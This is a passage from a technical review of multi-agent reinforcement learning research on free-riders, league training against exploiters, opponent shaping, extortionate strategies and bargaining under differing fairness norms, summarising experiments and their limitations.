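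Under the game's rules, a script that scores 3.93 in a single match at this level of waste cannot have collected more than about 14 units. But Savcı's figure is an average over five training runs, and the script could have collected far more in any run where the team mostly gave in. The study does not report how much of the resource survived these matches, so how much the script gained is unknown. It is clearer that the attack can leave the cooperators with almost nothing, even if the free-rider also loses something. An exploiter rewarded for its lead over the others would therefore have an incentive to use it.

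The study also does not report how the comparison team performed against the script. That team had trained against exactly this kind of constant claimer, so it might have done better here than the league-trained team.

### Learning to carry out a threat

In a further experiment, Savcı set c to 1, so that contesting earned a cooperator nothing. Hand-written rules still worked. They tracked how often each agent claimed, and responded to a free-rider by claiming too, some permanently and others tit-for-tat. Learning exploiters got exactly their fair share against these rules, and the defence wasted nothing. Policies trained in a league left the exploiter with about 1.8 times its fair share, because they punished only some of the time.

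This result is hard to reconcile with Savcı's broader claim that decentralised defence works only to the extent that contesting benefits the agent that does it. The hand-written rules deterred learners even where contesting brought no such benefit, as the theory of repeated games predicts. The league, however, failed to teach agents a reliable threat. Savcı does not recommend using the hand-written rules instead, because they depend on a threshold chosen for a known kind of cheating. When c is below 1, permanent punishment would also waste resources that a more measured response could recover.

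Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found a similar difficulty in a pricing game, where firms "cooperate" by keeping prices high at their customers' expense. They trained small language models against a rival that kept undercutting them. At best the models learned to match its cuts, and in four of nine runs this made a 10% cut unprofitable for a copy of the same model. None learned to wage the costly price war that would have deterred the rival, because they rarely tried one. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the models learned to wage them, but in three of four runs they did so only in situations like those where the researchers had imposed one. Training against cheats may not be enough to teach an agent a punishment that lowers its own payoff when it tries it.

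### Whether the league was necessary

Savcı compared the league with two simpler arrangements, in which either one or four adversaries kept learning alongside the cooperators. With c at 0.3, the free-ride factor averaged about 1.48 under all three arrangements. With c at 0.5, the averages ranged from 1.18 to 1.46, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

The paper draws two different conclusions from this. Its comparison section calls the three arrangements statistically indistinguishable and says that training against any learned exploiter is what matters. Its list of limitations says that results with a single adversary vary between runs when c is low, and that the league is needed for consistency. With five runs per arrangement and no comparison at c = 0.7 or 0.9, the experiment can't show which conclusion is right. The league might still be worth the extra training where contests are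 more wasteful.

At the two lower levels of waste, longer training does not seem to explain the league's advantage over training against a fixed adversary. The league's cooperators trained for 7,200 updates in total, while those facing the fixed adversary had only 3,000. But the team with four learning adversaries also had only 3,000 updates, and it did about as well as the league. The benefit at these levels seems to come from adversaries that learn.

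The choice of network also affected how much an exploiter could free-ride. Savcı trained other designs in the same kind of league and measured their average free-ride factor against a trained exploiter. CAN scored 1.37, and a recurrent network, which reads the agents one after another, scored 1.56. Two designs that averaged the information about all agents scored 1.78 and 1.75, but they had less training. With the same reduced training, CAN scored 1.57.

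### The same league with other ideas of fairness

The clearest sign of defensive play came when Savcı kept the league and changed what the cooperators were trying to achieve. Earlier research on fair agents supplied three objectives:

- GGF adds up the agents' takings but gives the most weight to those who have least.
- SOTO starts by rewarding each agent for its own takings and gradually shifts to a fair result for the team.
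- FEN rewards each agent for a high team average and for staying close to that average.

When trained without free-riders, GGF teams always yielded, with a free-ride factor of 6, and SOTO teams always claimed. Each FEN run ended in one pattern or the other, most often yielding when c was 0.5.

The next table shows the results after league training. Each cell gives the share of the resource delivered when nobody cheated, then the free-ride factor under the worse of the two attacks.

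| Objective | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGF | 94%, 1.60 | 98%, 2.04 | 99%, 2.88 | 99%, 4.76 |
| SOTO | 90%, 1.55 | 98%, 2.02 | 97%, 2.50 | 99%, 4.26 |
| FEN | 70%, 1.04 | 50%, 1.02 | 37%, 1.78 | 63%, 4.07 |
| CAN's objective | 97%, 1.28 | 97%, 1.72 | 99%, 2.29 | 100%, 3.93 |

With c at 0.3 and 0.5, the FEN teams learned to always contest, even though a third of their training games had no free-riders. They delivered 70% and 50% of the resource, exactly 1 − c, even when no free-rider was present. One likely reason is that FEN penalises an agent for deviating from the average, and constant contesting keeps all agents equal with or without a free-rider.

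Savcı writes that the same thing happened with c at 0.7, but the averages of 37% and 1.78 suggest that at least one of the five runs ended differently. With c at 0.9, some runs ended in constant claiming and others in giving in to free-riders. An average of 63% would fit two runs of constant claiming and three of giving in.

League training moved SOTO in the opposite direction, from constant claiming to an efficient policy that a committed free-rider could exploit. GGF remained efficient and became much harder to exploit, though it too yielded to the script as c rose. With the same exploiters and share of benign games, league training can therefore make agents more or less defensive, depending on the reward.

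Savcı attributes CAN's lead to its objective, but the three older objectives ran on a simpler network without attention, so the lead could also come from the network. The lead was also modest in places. Savcı counted a result as good if the team delivered at least 95% and kept the free-ride factor at or below 1.6. CAN met this standard only with c at 0.3, where GGF's delivery was one percentage point too low.

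### Larger teams and groups of free-riders

CAN works with teams of any size, so Savcı moved the policy trained with six agents into larger teams without further training. In a team of 24, a lone free-rider took 1.85 times its fair share with c at 0.3 and 8.8 times with c at 0.9. The policy detected the free-rider too late. In a team of 48 with c at 0.9, the free-rider collected whole units while the cooperators barely contested for about the first 30 steps.

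Delay is so costly because uncontested units are worth much more than contested ones. If a team of N takes L steps to notice a free-rider and contests every step after that, the factor is roughly

N × L / (L + (100 − L)(1 − c)).

For a team of 24 and a delay of five steps, this gives 1.7 when c is 0.3 and 8.3 when c is 0.9, both close to the measured results. A lone free-rider is harder to notice in a larger team because its behaviour makes up a smaller part of any average. When the number of free-riders grew in proportion to the team, the policy did at least as well in large teams as in small ones.

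Training on teams of different sizes did not solve the problem at high waste. Two changes to the network helped when used together. One added a signal showing who had claimed on the previous step, and the other added a component that responded to the most suspicious agent instead of to an average. With c at 0.9, together they cut the factor from 8.9 to 4.6 in teams of 24 and from 20.2 to 6.9 in teams of 48.

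Coordinated groups caused less trouble than lone free-riders. Savcı trained another team of six with up to four free-riders and tested it against groups that shared a policy. A lone exploiter scored between 1.13 and 1.60, while groups of two or three scored between 1.00 and 1.11. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because three free-riders in a team of six cannot take more than twice their fair share.

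### Games where contesting pays less

Savcı also changed the rules of the game. In one version, three units became available at each step and a free-rider could claim only one, which limited its factor to about 2. CAN averaged 1.60 and delivered the whole resource when nobody cheated. In another version, a quarter of the units were worth 3.25 and the rest 0.25. CAN stayed efficient, but with c at 0.9 the exploiter took 4.05 times its fair share because contesting even a valuable unit returned little.

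A third version gave contested units to whichever claimer was already richest, so a worst-off cooperator could gain nothing by contesting a richer free-rider. The exploiter took about 5.5 times its fair share, nearly the maximum of 6. League training failed almost completely, even though the agents could observe everything they could in the original game.

### One study and its nearest neighbour

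All these results come from one independent researcher's experiments with small, abstract games. The main comparison pools 15 training runs for the league and 10 for the fixed adversary at each level of waste, but most of the other tests use five runs. Savcı has published the code and announced further work on policies that learn to commit to a threat. Neither that work nor an independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026.

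The test with benign partners was also easy. Every cooperator used the same policy, so the team never met well-meaning agents that had trained elsewhere. Cooperation required no negotiation or shared plan, because the rules already distributed unclaimed units fairly. A well-meaning agent from another team that sometimes claimed a unit out of turn might look like a free-rider and set off wasteful contests. Cross-play with separately trained teams would measure how often this happens.

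The closest independent evidence comes from Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They trained a learning rule, a network that adjusts an agent's strategy after each 20-round match, and then trained it further for six rounds of training with new exploiters among its opponents. Of this further training, 30% was against exploiters, 30% against copies of the agent, and the rest against simple learners and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

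Lee and colleagues measured exploitability as the score of a fresh exploiter minus the score of a standard reference strategy against the same agent. In matching pennies, a zero-sum guessing game, league training lowered it from 0.376 to 0.144 points per round. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma it fell from 0.106 to 0.078, a change too small to distinguish from chance over five runs. The agent was less exploitable in the dilemma to begin with, so there was less to reduce. The league also weighted exploiters by how much they lowered the agent's score, and the agent's loss matches the exploiter's gain only in a zero-sum game.

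After league training, copies of the agent still cooperated with one another in 93.4% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent's average score against other methods hardly changed, from 2.16 to 2.18 points per round. But it treated a simple learner much worse than it treated its copies. By the end of their matches, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the league-trained agent in only 16.4%.

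## Small-scale experiments on repeated dilemmas

Lee and colleagues' agents still cooperated with copies of themselves after league training. The league mixed exploiters, copies, simple learners and fixed strategies, so it is hard to tell which of these sustained cooperation. Several smaller experiments test components like these separately.

### Anticipating how an opponent will learn

An ordinary reinforcement learner treats its opponent's policy as fixed. Two such learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting, because neither allows for the effect of its defections on what the other learns. Opponent shaping, the technique behind the manipulators in rational policy gradient, takes that effect into account. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018 with a method called LOLA. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' parameters and V₁ is the agent's expected return, an ordinary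 learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while LOLA tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change the opponent would make in one learning step. That change depends on how the agent plays, so the agent learns to behave in ways that make cooperation profitable for its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA arrives at tit-for-tat. A 2022 refinement called POLA made the approach work for neural networks in the Coin Game, a version of Coins on a 3×3 grid, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) carries it over to language models.

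LOLA and POLA look only a few learning steps ahead, whereas an exploiter may train for thousands. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) tested POLA agents in the Coin Game against an opponent that approximated a best response by simulating many continuations of the game to choose each move. This opponent earned more by sometimes taking the POLA agents' coins than it would have by cooperating throughout.

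### Training against a detective

Best Response Shaping trains the agent against a network called the detective, which approximates the best response to whatever policy the agent currently has. Training in the Coin Game repeats three steps:

1. For each move open to the detective, simulate the next few steps of the game against the agent and average the detective's rewards. These averages summarise how the agent reacts.
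2. Train the detective, which receives the averages as input, to earn as much as it can against current and past versions of the agent.
3. Train the agent against the detective.

In the third step, the agent's parameters move in the direction

R₁ × Σ [∇ log π₁(aₜ) + ∇ log π₂(bₜ | π₁)],

averaged over many games. Here R₁ is the agent's return, aₜ and bₜ are the two players' moves, and π₁ and π₂ are their policies. The first term is the usual one and makes the agent's own successful moves more likely. The second favours changes to the agent's policy that lead the detective to choose moves that are good for the agent. With an ordinary opponent this term would be zero, because the opponent's policy does not take the agent's policy as an input.

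A frozen exploiter in a league is an ordinary opponent in this sense. Suppose it trained against an unconditional cooperator and learned to defect in every round. It will keep defecting after the main agent learns to retaliate, so the main agent faces the scripted exploiter from the ten-round calculation, against which constant defection scores best. A newly trained exploiter would respond to retaliation, but by the time it joins the league, the main agent may have learned to defect constantly too. Exploiters that adjust to the main agent's current policy, as the detective does, would avoid this problem.

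The results in the Coin Game were good on both measures. The table gives average returns, with an unconditional cooperator for comparison.

| Opponent | Best Response Shaping | POLA | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Always defect | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.31 |

The opponent that simulated its moves in advance always cooperated with the agents from Best Response Shaping (BRS) because it found no better response. POLA lost less to a constant defector, partly because it defected more in general. When the two kinds of agent played each other, POLA cooperated at the start only 56% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the BRS agents. If its partner defected while it was cooperating, POLA retaliated on the next turn in 31% of cases, compared with 84% for the BRS agents. POLA would have looked safer in a test against a constant defector, but a best-responding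 opponent could exploit it.

These figures come from three training runs of the new method and six of POLA. Training the detective without past versions of the agent or the random noise that normally varied them gave similar but less consistent results. Aghajohari and colleagues warn that more complex games may need a more varied set of agents than the one they used.

### What the agents learned without self-play

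Besides training against the detective, the agents trained against copies of themselves. When Aghajohari and colleagues removed this self-play term, the agents still deterred defection but stopped cooperating with each other. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, the full method produced tit-for-tat, while the version without self-play produced what they call cynic tit-for-tat, a strategy that defects first and then copies the partner's previous move.

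The cynic's first defection raises its score because a best-responding opponent tolerates it. With the payoffs and match length of the ten-round calculation, the opponent's best reply to the cynic is to cooperate for nine rounds, even though it is exploited in one of them, and defect in the last. The cynic then earns 29 points, 2 more than tit-for-tat. The next table shows how both strategies do with other partners.

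| Main agent | A copy of itself | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Best-responding exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Cynic tit-for-tat | 10 | 25 | 32 | 29 |

Two cynics defect against each other in every round. A cynic and a tit-for-tat player take turns exploiting each other, because each copies the other's last move.

In a league of best-responding exploiters and tit-for-tat partners, tit-for-tat outscores the cynic only while exploiters make up less than 5/7 (about 71%) of the matches. If the partners instead cooperate unconditionally, the cynic outscores tit-for-tat by 2 points whatever the mix. Best-responding exploiters therefore do not guarantee good behaviour, because they make reciprocity more profitable than constant defection but also reward an agent for taking the first advantage.

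In the Coin Game, the agents without self-play earned a high return from the opponent that simulated its moves, and that opponent earned considerably less than it had with the full method. The agents also exploited unconditional cooperators and failed to cooperate with their own copies. Aghajohari and colleagues compare this behaviour to extortion. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where they could calculate returns exactly, the agents learned an extortionate strategy.

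### How extortion works

Press and Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies. For the extortioner described earlier, the relation is

own score − 1 = 3 × (partner's score − 1),

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. One strategy that achieves this looks only at the previous round:

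| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Extortioner cooperated, partner defected | 1/2 |
| Extortioner defected, partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

An extortioner's partner earns most by always cooperating, so a partner that adapts only to raise its own score will learn to cooperate, even though the extortioner gains more from it. Generous strategies use the same construction to sustain mutual cooperation. *SODE* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, uses two extortionate and two generous strategies as fixed opponents.

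Training only against a best response pushes the main agent towards extortion. The detective accepts any arrangement that gives it a higher score than its alternatives, so the main agent earns most by offering it only slightly more than they would. An exploiter that maximises only its own score can thus turn the main agent into an exploiter as well.

### Why self-play restored cooperation

Ordinary self-play often ends in defection, so it may seem odd that adding it here restored cooperation. The difference lies in what happens when the agent's parameters change. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the agent cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y. The agent's expected payoff is

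3xy + 5(1 − x)y + (1 − x)(1 − y).

With y fixed, raising x lowers this payoff at a rate of 1 + y, so an ordinary learner moves towards defection. The term in Best Response Shaping instead treats the partner as an exact copy that changes with the agent. Setting y = x turns the payoff into 1 + 3x − x², which rises steadily from 1 at x = 0 to 3 at x = 1, so the agent moves towards cooperation from any starting point.

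Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in games that treat both players alike, this term amounts to training two copies of the agent on the sum of their rewards. When such a game is zero-sum, the sum is always zero, so the term has no effect. A developer who copied the design of a StarCraft league would therefore have no reason to include the term, even though in a dilemma it determines whether the agent cooperates with copies of itself.

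The term rewards only cooperation with copies. An agent could earn almost all of this reward by using its first move to identify them. It could open every match by defecting, then cooperate with any partner that also opened by defecting and defect against everyone else. Two copies would each earn 28 of the possible 30 points over ten rounds. A tit-for-tat player from another developer would open by cooperating and so face defection in all ten rounds.

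In the prisoner's dilemma, Best Response Shaping found plain tit-for-tat rather than such passwords. Lee and colleagues also gave both copies the pair's average score during self-play, and their agents cooperated about as readily with agents from other training runs as with exact copies. However, all those agents had trained by the same procedure with the same kinds of partner, so they were only mildly unfamiliar to each other.

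### Cooperation from a varied pool

Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas from agents that trained only on their own points. Half of each agent's matches were against another learning agent, and the rest were against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it faced, but it could remember the whole match.

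Two learning algorithms both produced cooperation between learning agents under this arrangement. The agents ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the fixed strategies, and also when the researchers kept those strategies but told the agents at the start of each match whom they were playing. Cooperation therefore depended on the agents both meeting varied partners and having to work out from the match itself what kind of partner they had.

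Friendly partners do not explain why the pool worked. In this experiment, an agent gained 2 points when its partner cooperated and lost 1 point when it cooperated itself. Cooperating therefore raised the agent's total score only if it increased the partner's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. Among random partners that react only to the agent's last move, about one in eight would meet this condition.

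Weis and colleagues propose that cooperation came from mutual extortion, following a mechanism that Meulemans and colleagues had described for agents that train across many of their partners' learning updates and so learn to influence them. They tested each stage separately:

1. An agent that trains against many fixed strategies learns to identify its partner during a match and switch to the best response.
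2. This flexibility makes it open to extortion. As described earlier, a new agent that trained against a frozen copy learned to extort it.
3. When two of these extortioners meet, each still adapts to its partner. Each finds that cooperating more brings a better response, so cooperation rises during the match.
4. Training then reinforces the more cooperative play, and over many matches both agents move further towards full cooperation.

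Two fixed extortioners would only defect against each other, so the third stage depends on the agents' ability to adapt. Against the extortioner in the earlier example, switching from constant defection to constant cooperation raises an agent's score from 1 to 1.91, and an agent that can learn will discover this.

The mechanism also explains why labels were harmful. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can follow a separate policy that lacks the adaptation it needs for unknown partners. The other learner then cannot extort it, and both end up defecting. Telling the main agent which league member it is facing might cause the same failure.

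One of the two algorithms was less stable. In the third stage, its extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues also found that partway through training, agents defected heavily once they had identified a fixed partner that did not behave like tit-for-tat. Agents trained with the pool thus learned to cooperate with partners that respond and to take advantage of those that don't. Weis and colleagues trained an exploiter against the agent from the first stage but did not report training one against the finished cooperators, so it is unknown how exploitable the cooperators are.

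### Partners that do not retaliate in time

An earlier method shows how quickly agents can stop cooperating when a partner never retaliates. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) added a "status-quo loss" to ordinary training. At each step, the agent also learns from an imagined future in which both players repeat their last moves up to ten times. A player that has just been cheated therefore expects the cheating to continue, and quickly starts defecting too. Cheating then no longer brings an advantage, which leaves mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both players.

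Pairs of these agents cooperated almost perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. Badjatiya and colleagues then trained one agent with a partner that always defected in the Coin Game, and another with a partner that always cooperated. Both trained agents learned to always defect. The researchers regard the second result as a strength, because exploiting an unconditional cooperator earns the most points.

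The same imagined repetition explains both outcomes. Exploitation soon leads to mutual defection if the partner reacts, but if the partner never reacts, repeating the last successful theft looks like a very good strategy. As in the ten-round calculation, filling a league with unconditional cooperators would train the main agent to exploit them.

Retaliation can also come too late. In experiments in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), partners treated the agent according to its reputation, which spread through gossip. The agent learned to distinguish between partners, but in one group it also defected periodically against partners in good standing. Each time, it collected the 5-point payoff before gossip lowered its reputation. It averaged 3.62 points, compared with 3 for steady mutual cooperation. Benign partners in a league therefore need to retaliate soon enough and strongly enough that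 occasional defection scores no better than steady cooperation.

### Punishment with a time limit

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) built punishment into the agent instead of relying on it to emerge from training. Their agent predicts how its partner will respond to each possible move. Without seeing the partner's actual rewards, it then estimates the partner's benefit by applying its own value function with the roles reversed. Adding this estimate to its own expected reward gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a hostile one.

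The cooperative policy worked well with copies of itself but was easy to exploit. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, it scored 0.7 points per round against an ordinary selfish learner, which scored 3.7. The full method therefore keeps a running total of how much worse the partner's moves are than expected from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to its hostile policy for a set number of steps, then resets the total and returns to cooperation.

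With this switch, the same type of selfish learner learned to cooperate. The pair jointly scored 5.99 out of a possible 6 points, while two selfish learners playing each other scored 2. The result was the same whether the switching agent was still learning or had frozen policies. The frozen version tests exploitability, because the selfish learner could search for weaknesses in an agent that no longer changed. It apparently found almost none, though a longer or more varied search might discover how much cheating stays below the threshold.

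The benefit did not carry over fully to CleanUp-Lite, a game in which two players collect apples that grow only if someone does the unrewarded work of cleaning a river. Players can also "zap" each other, which removes the victim from play for a few rounds. When paired with a selfish learner, the agent that always used its cooperative policy reached an average joint score of 18, and the agent that could punish reached 16. Two selfish learners averaged 14. The results varied too much between runs to rank the three pairings, but the punishing agent attempted about twice as many zaps as the cooperative one. An agent that treats poor results as a sign of cheating may punish a partner that is only coordinating badly.

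### Exploiters and strangers in the same experiment

The experiments preserved cooperation in different ways, and most of them included a comparison in which it failed.

| Experiment | What sustained cooperation | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aghajohari and colleagues | Self-play in which both copies change together | Agents defect first or extort |
| Weis and colleagues | Varied partners that the agent has to identify by itself | Mutual defection |
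| Badjatiya and colleagues | Partners that react to being cheated | Constant defection |
| Morri and colleagues | Concern for the partner, backed by timed punishment | Without punishment, a selfish learner exploits the agent |

Exploiters did not produce cooperation by themselves in any of the four experiments. Best-responding opponents taught agents to retaliate, but something else had to make mutual cooperation worth more to them than extortion. None of the experiments tested a finished agent with well-meaning partners trained by other methods. The closest case paired Best Response Shaping agents with POLA agents, but the POLA agents often defected first.

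Lee and colleagues come nearer to a combined test. They measured their league-trained agent's exploitability with new exploiters and also entered it in a tournament with other methods. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent earned 2.58 points per round with a version of LOLA, which earned 2.76. Full cooperation would have given each 3, so the two cooperated fairly well despite their different training. With M-FOS, which had been trained to exploit simple learners, the agent earned 1.73 and its opponent 2.00.

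The tournament also included Chicken, in which both players get 3 if they both yield and 0 if they both insist. If only one insists, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. An agent trained in the prisoner's dilemma did not yield to M-FOS and earned 0.11 points per round. Agents trained in Chicken with the same method learned to yield, and earned 0.98 against M-FOS, which earned almost 3.9. Their exploitability, with tit-for-tat as the reference strategy, was 0.885, compared with 0.020 for the agent trained in the prisoner's dilemma.

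Both kinds of agent earned about 2.9 points with copies of themselves, so a test of cooperation alone would not have distinguished them. A developer would not have seen the problem in the main agent's own score either, because the agent that gave in scored higher. An agent trained to maximise its own points against opponents that refuse to yield can learn to submit, even in a procedure designed to make it harder to exploit.

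Some results in this field have also been hard to reproduce. When Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the prisoner's dilemma results of LOQA, another opponent-shaping method, only one of six runs succeeded. None of their six runs succeeded for Advantage Alignment, a related method, although they had to rebuild that experiment without the original code. They did not try to reproduce Best Response Shaping.

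## Bargaining and negotiation between agents with different values

The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, so an agent can treat any departure from it as cheating. In a negotiation, several deals may benefit both sides, and each side may prefer a different one. A partner that rejects a proposal could be an exploiter or could sincerely consider the deal unfair.

### Two outcomes with a claim to fairness

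*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies bargaining between agents with different values, using a game where two players choose between two concerts and gain only if they choose the same one.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria. The row player prefers Bach and the column player prefers Stravinsky.

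A welfare function ranks outcomes by how good they are for the players as a group. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs, which ranks Bach higher, by 5 to 4. The egalitarian function counts only the worse-off player's payoff, which ranks Stravinsky higher, by 2 to 1. The Nash function multiplies the two players' gains over having no agreement. Both concerts score 4, but a shared coin toss between them scores 4.5 because it gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when developers separately train agents on welfare functions that rank different outcomes highest.

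Some demands have no such principle behind them. If the two outcomes gave payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the column player would prefer (1, 11), but no impartial welfare function would rank it higher. An agent could reasonably treat a partner that insisted on (1, 11) as an exploiter. The agent can't identify exploiters this way in the concert game, because a selfish column player and a sincere egalitarian make the same demand.

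### Separately trained agents fail together

Stastny and colleagues compared two dilemmas, the prisoner's dilemma and Coins, with two bargaining games, a repeated concert game and a version of Coins in which two coins appear at a time. In this version, both players have to step on a Cooperation coin together to collect it, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin maximises the total payoff, while a welfare function that penalises inequality lets the less favoured player occasionally take a Disagreement coin.

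Some agents trained with LOLA, the opponent-shaping method. Others used a variant of Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat for complex games, which follows a cooperative policy chosen by a welfare function and punishes partners that depart from it. In the dilemmas, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated with each other. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse.

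The problem also arose with LOLA, which has no welfare function. Separate runs in the concert game settled on different concerts, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate with each other. Self-play in a league could settle on a norm by accident in the same way.

The tit-for-tat agents failed for two reasons. In the concert game, they had no other policy to switch to, although they didn't mistake the partner's choice for cheating. In the coin game, they classified some of the partner's moves as defection and punished them, even though the partner was following an impartial welfare function. An agent that had learned to retaliate against exploiters could make the same mistake.

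### Agents that can switch norms

Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. When its partner departs from the expected behaviour, this norm-adaptive agent first checks whether the partner is following a different welfare function. If so, it picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that it classifies as defection.

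The next table shows how well pairs did in the coin game. A score of 0 means complete breakdown, and 1 means the best possible result under whichever of the two welfare functions rates the outcome higher.

| Row agent accepts | Partner accepts only the highest total | Partner accepts only low inequality | Partner accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Only low inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
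| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the worst pairing, making one agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on the agent. Disagreement was harmless when the two agents swapped norms, with a score of 0.92, likely because each agent's norm then favoured its partner, so neither was demanding more for itself.

The researchers supplied the welfare functions and wrote the switching rule by hand, so these agents did not learn to be flexible. Each agent also knew its partner's rewards.

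### The tradeoff, premise by premise

An agent that accepts either norm will end up following the low-inequality norm whenever its partner accepts nothing else. Stastny and colleagues conclude that the flexibility that prevents breakdown also lets a partner gain by refusing to bend. They call a policy exploitable if it is not part of an equilibrium, meaning that some player could gain by changing policy. In the concert game, their argument has five steps:

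1. Two efficient outcomes are equilibria, and each player prefers a different one.
2. Developers train their agents separately, so a partner may follow either norm.
3. If both players insist on their preferred norm, neither can get more than the other's norm would have given it.
4. The players can therefore reach an efficient outcome only if one of them gives in.
5. If an agent gives in whenever its partner insists, the partner gains by insisting.

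The third step follows from the definition of an equilibrium. If the column player keeps to the Stravinsky equilibrium, the row player cannot gain by leaving it, so it gets at most 2. Likewise, if the row player keeps to the Bach equilibrium, the column player gets at most 1 by leaving it. Stastny and colleagues state this limit for every pairing of the two norms, but the definition alone guarantees it only when each player insists on the norm it prefers.

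Limiting the column player to 1 also protects the row player. A column player that can get 2 by holding out for Stravinsky has no reason to accept 1 from Bach, so a row player that wants to enforce Bach must leave an insistent partner with no more than 1. It doesn't have to leave the partner with 0, although some equilibrium policies would. Stastny and colleagues prove that agents with harsh punishments can end up permanently punishing each other, even though each does well with a copy of itself.

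### Would it help to verify a partner's values?

The first four steps concern payoffs and policies and do not depend on hidden values. Stastny and colleagues assume throughout that both players know each other's rewards. They add that the limit holds even if the players can coordinate through reliable messages.

Hidden values matter in the fifth step. An agent that could verify its partner's norm could give in to sincere egalitarians and refuse bluffers, who would then have no reason to pretend. But being stubborn would still be an advantage, because a developer who expected others to respect sincere norms could train an agent to sincerely hold a convenient one. To prevent this, other developers would have to know why the norm was chosen, or agree on acceptable norms in advance. This is an inference from the argument, since the experiments did not include verification.

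Economic theory suggests that even a reliable judge would not end bluffing. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021) models two players dividing a sum of money. Some players have evidence for their demand and never give in, while others have none but pretend they do. A player can threaten to go to court, where the judge sees who has evidence. Players without evidence still make this threat sometimes, because calling the bluff costs the other side money. The option can hurt the player who has it, since not using it suggests a lack of evidence. If both players can go to court very easily, negotiations may go on forever.

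When agents' interests conflict, communication cannot replace verification. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou et al., 2018) trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of items whose value to each agent was private. Selfish agents were rewarded for their own score, and prosocial agents for the pair's total. The agents could exchange messages made of arbitrary symbols. A classifier predicted one agent's private values from prosocial pairs' messages with 81% accuracy. For selfish pairs, its accuracy was 21% for one agent and 25% for the other, close to the 20% expected by chance. When agents could communicate only through these messages, prosocial pairs achieved 99% of the highest possible total and selfish pairs achieved 75%.

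Knowing a partner's values can also help an exploiter. Cao and colleagues trained a selfish agent in a community of ten others, one of them prosocial. When the selfish agent moved first and the agents could see each other's proposals, it negotiated items from the prosocial agent worth 81% of the whole pool's value to it. Giving each agent a name tag raised this share to 96%. With five prosocial agents in the community, the tags raised it from 82% to 100%. The tags did not reveal who was prosocial, but the selfish agent could learn that from experience. A system that makes benign partners easy to recognise may therefore also need to protect them.

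### What an insisting exploiter would teach

Stastny and colleagues did not train their agents against exploiters, so we have to infer the effect of a league on these games from the payoffs. Suppose the main agent is the row player in the concert game. Before each round, its partner demands one of the concerts, and the main agent accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both get 0.

An exploiter that always demands Stravinsky teaches the main agent to give in, because accepting earns 2 and refusing earns nothing. The exploiter gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get from Bach. The main agent loses nothing by giving in to a sincere egalitarian, since both players get 2. However, learning to give in makes the main agent easier to exploit, and adding more exploiters of this kind would only reinforce the behaviour. Lee and colleagues' Chicken agents learned to yield in much the same way.

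An exploiter that adapts to the main agent instead teaches it to stand firm. If the main agent refuses, the exploiter does better by demanding Bach and taking 1, which gives the main agent 4. But when the main agent stands firm against a sincere egalitarian that will not give way, both get 0 instead of 2, so each loses 20 points over ten rounds.

Some responses fall between these two. *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior*, an online discussion, describes rejecting unfair offers at random, often enough that a greedier demand earns less on average. *Cooperative Oracles* develops a related proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which each player has a set of outcomes it does not regard as exploitation. In the concert game, the main agent could accept Stravinsky 45% of the time. A bluffer would then earn 0.9 on average by demanding Stravinsky, less than the 1 it could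 get from Bach.

The table compares four responses. In the last one, the main agent treats a shared coin toss as the fair outcome, which would give a cooperative partner 1.5.

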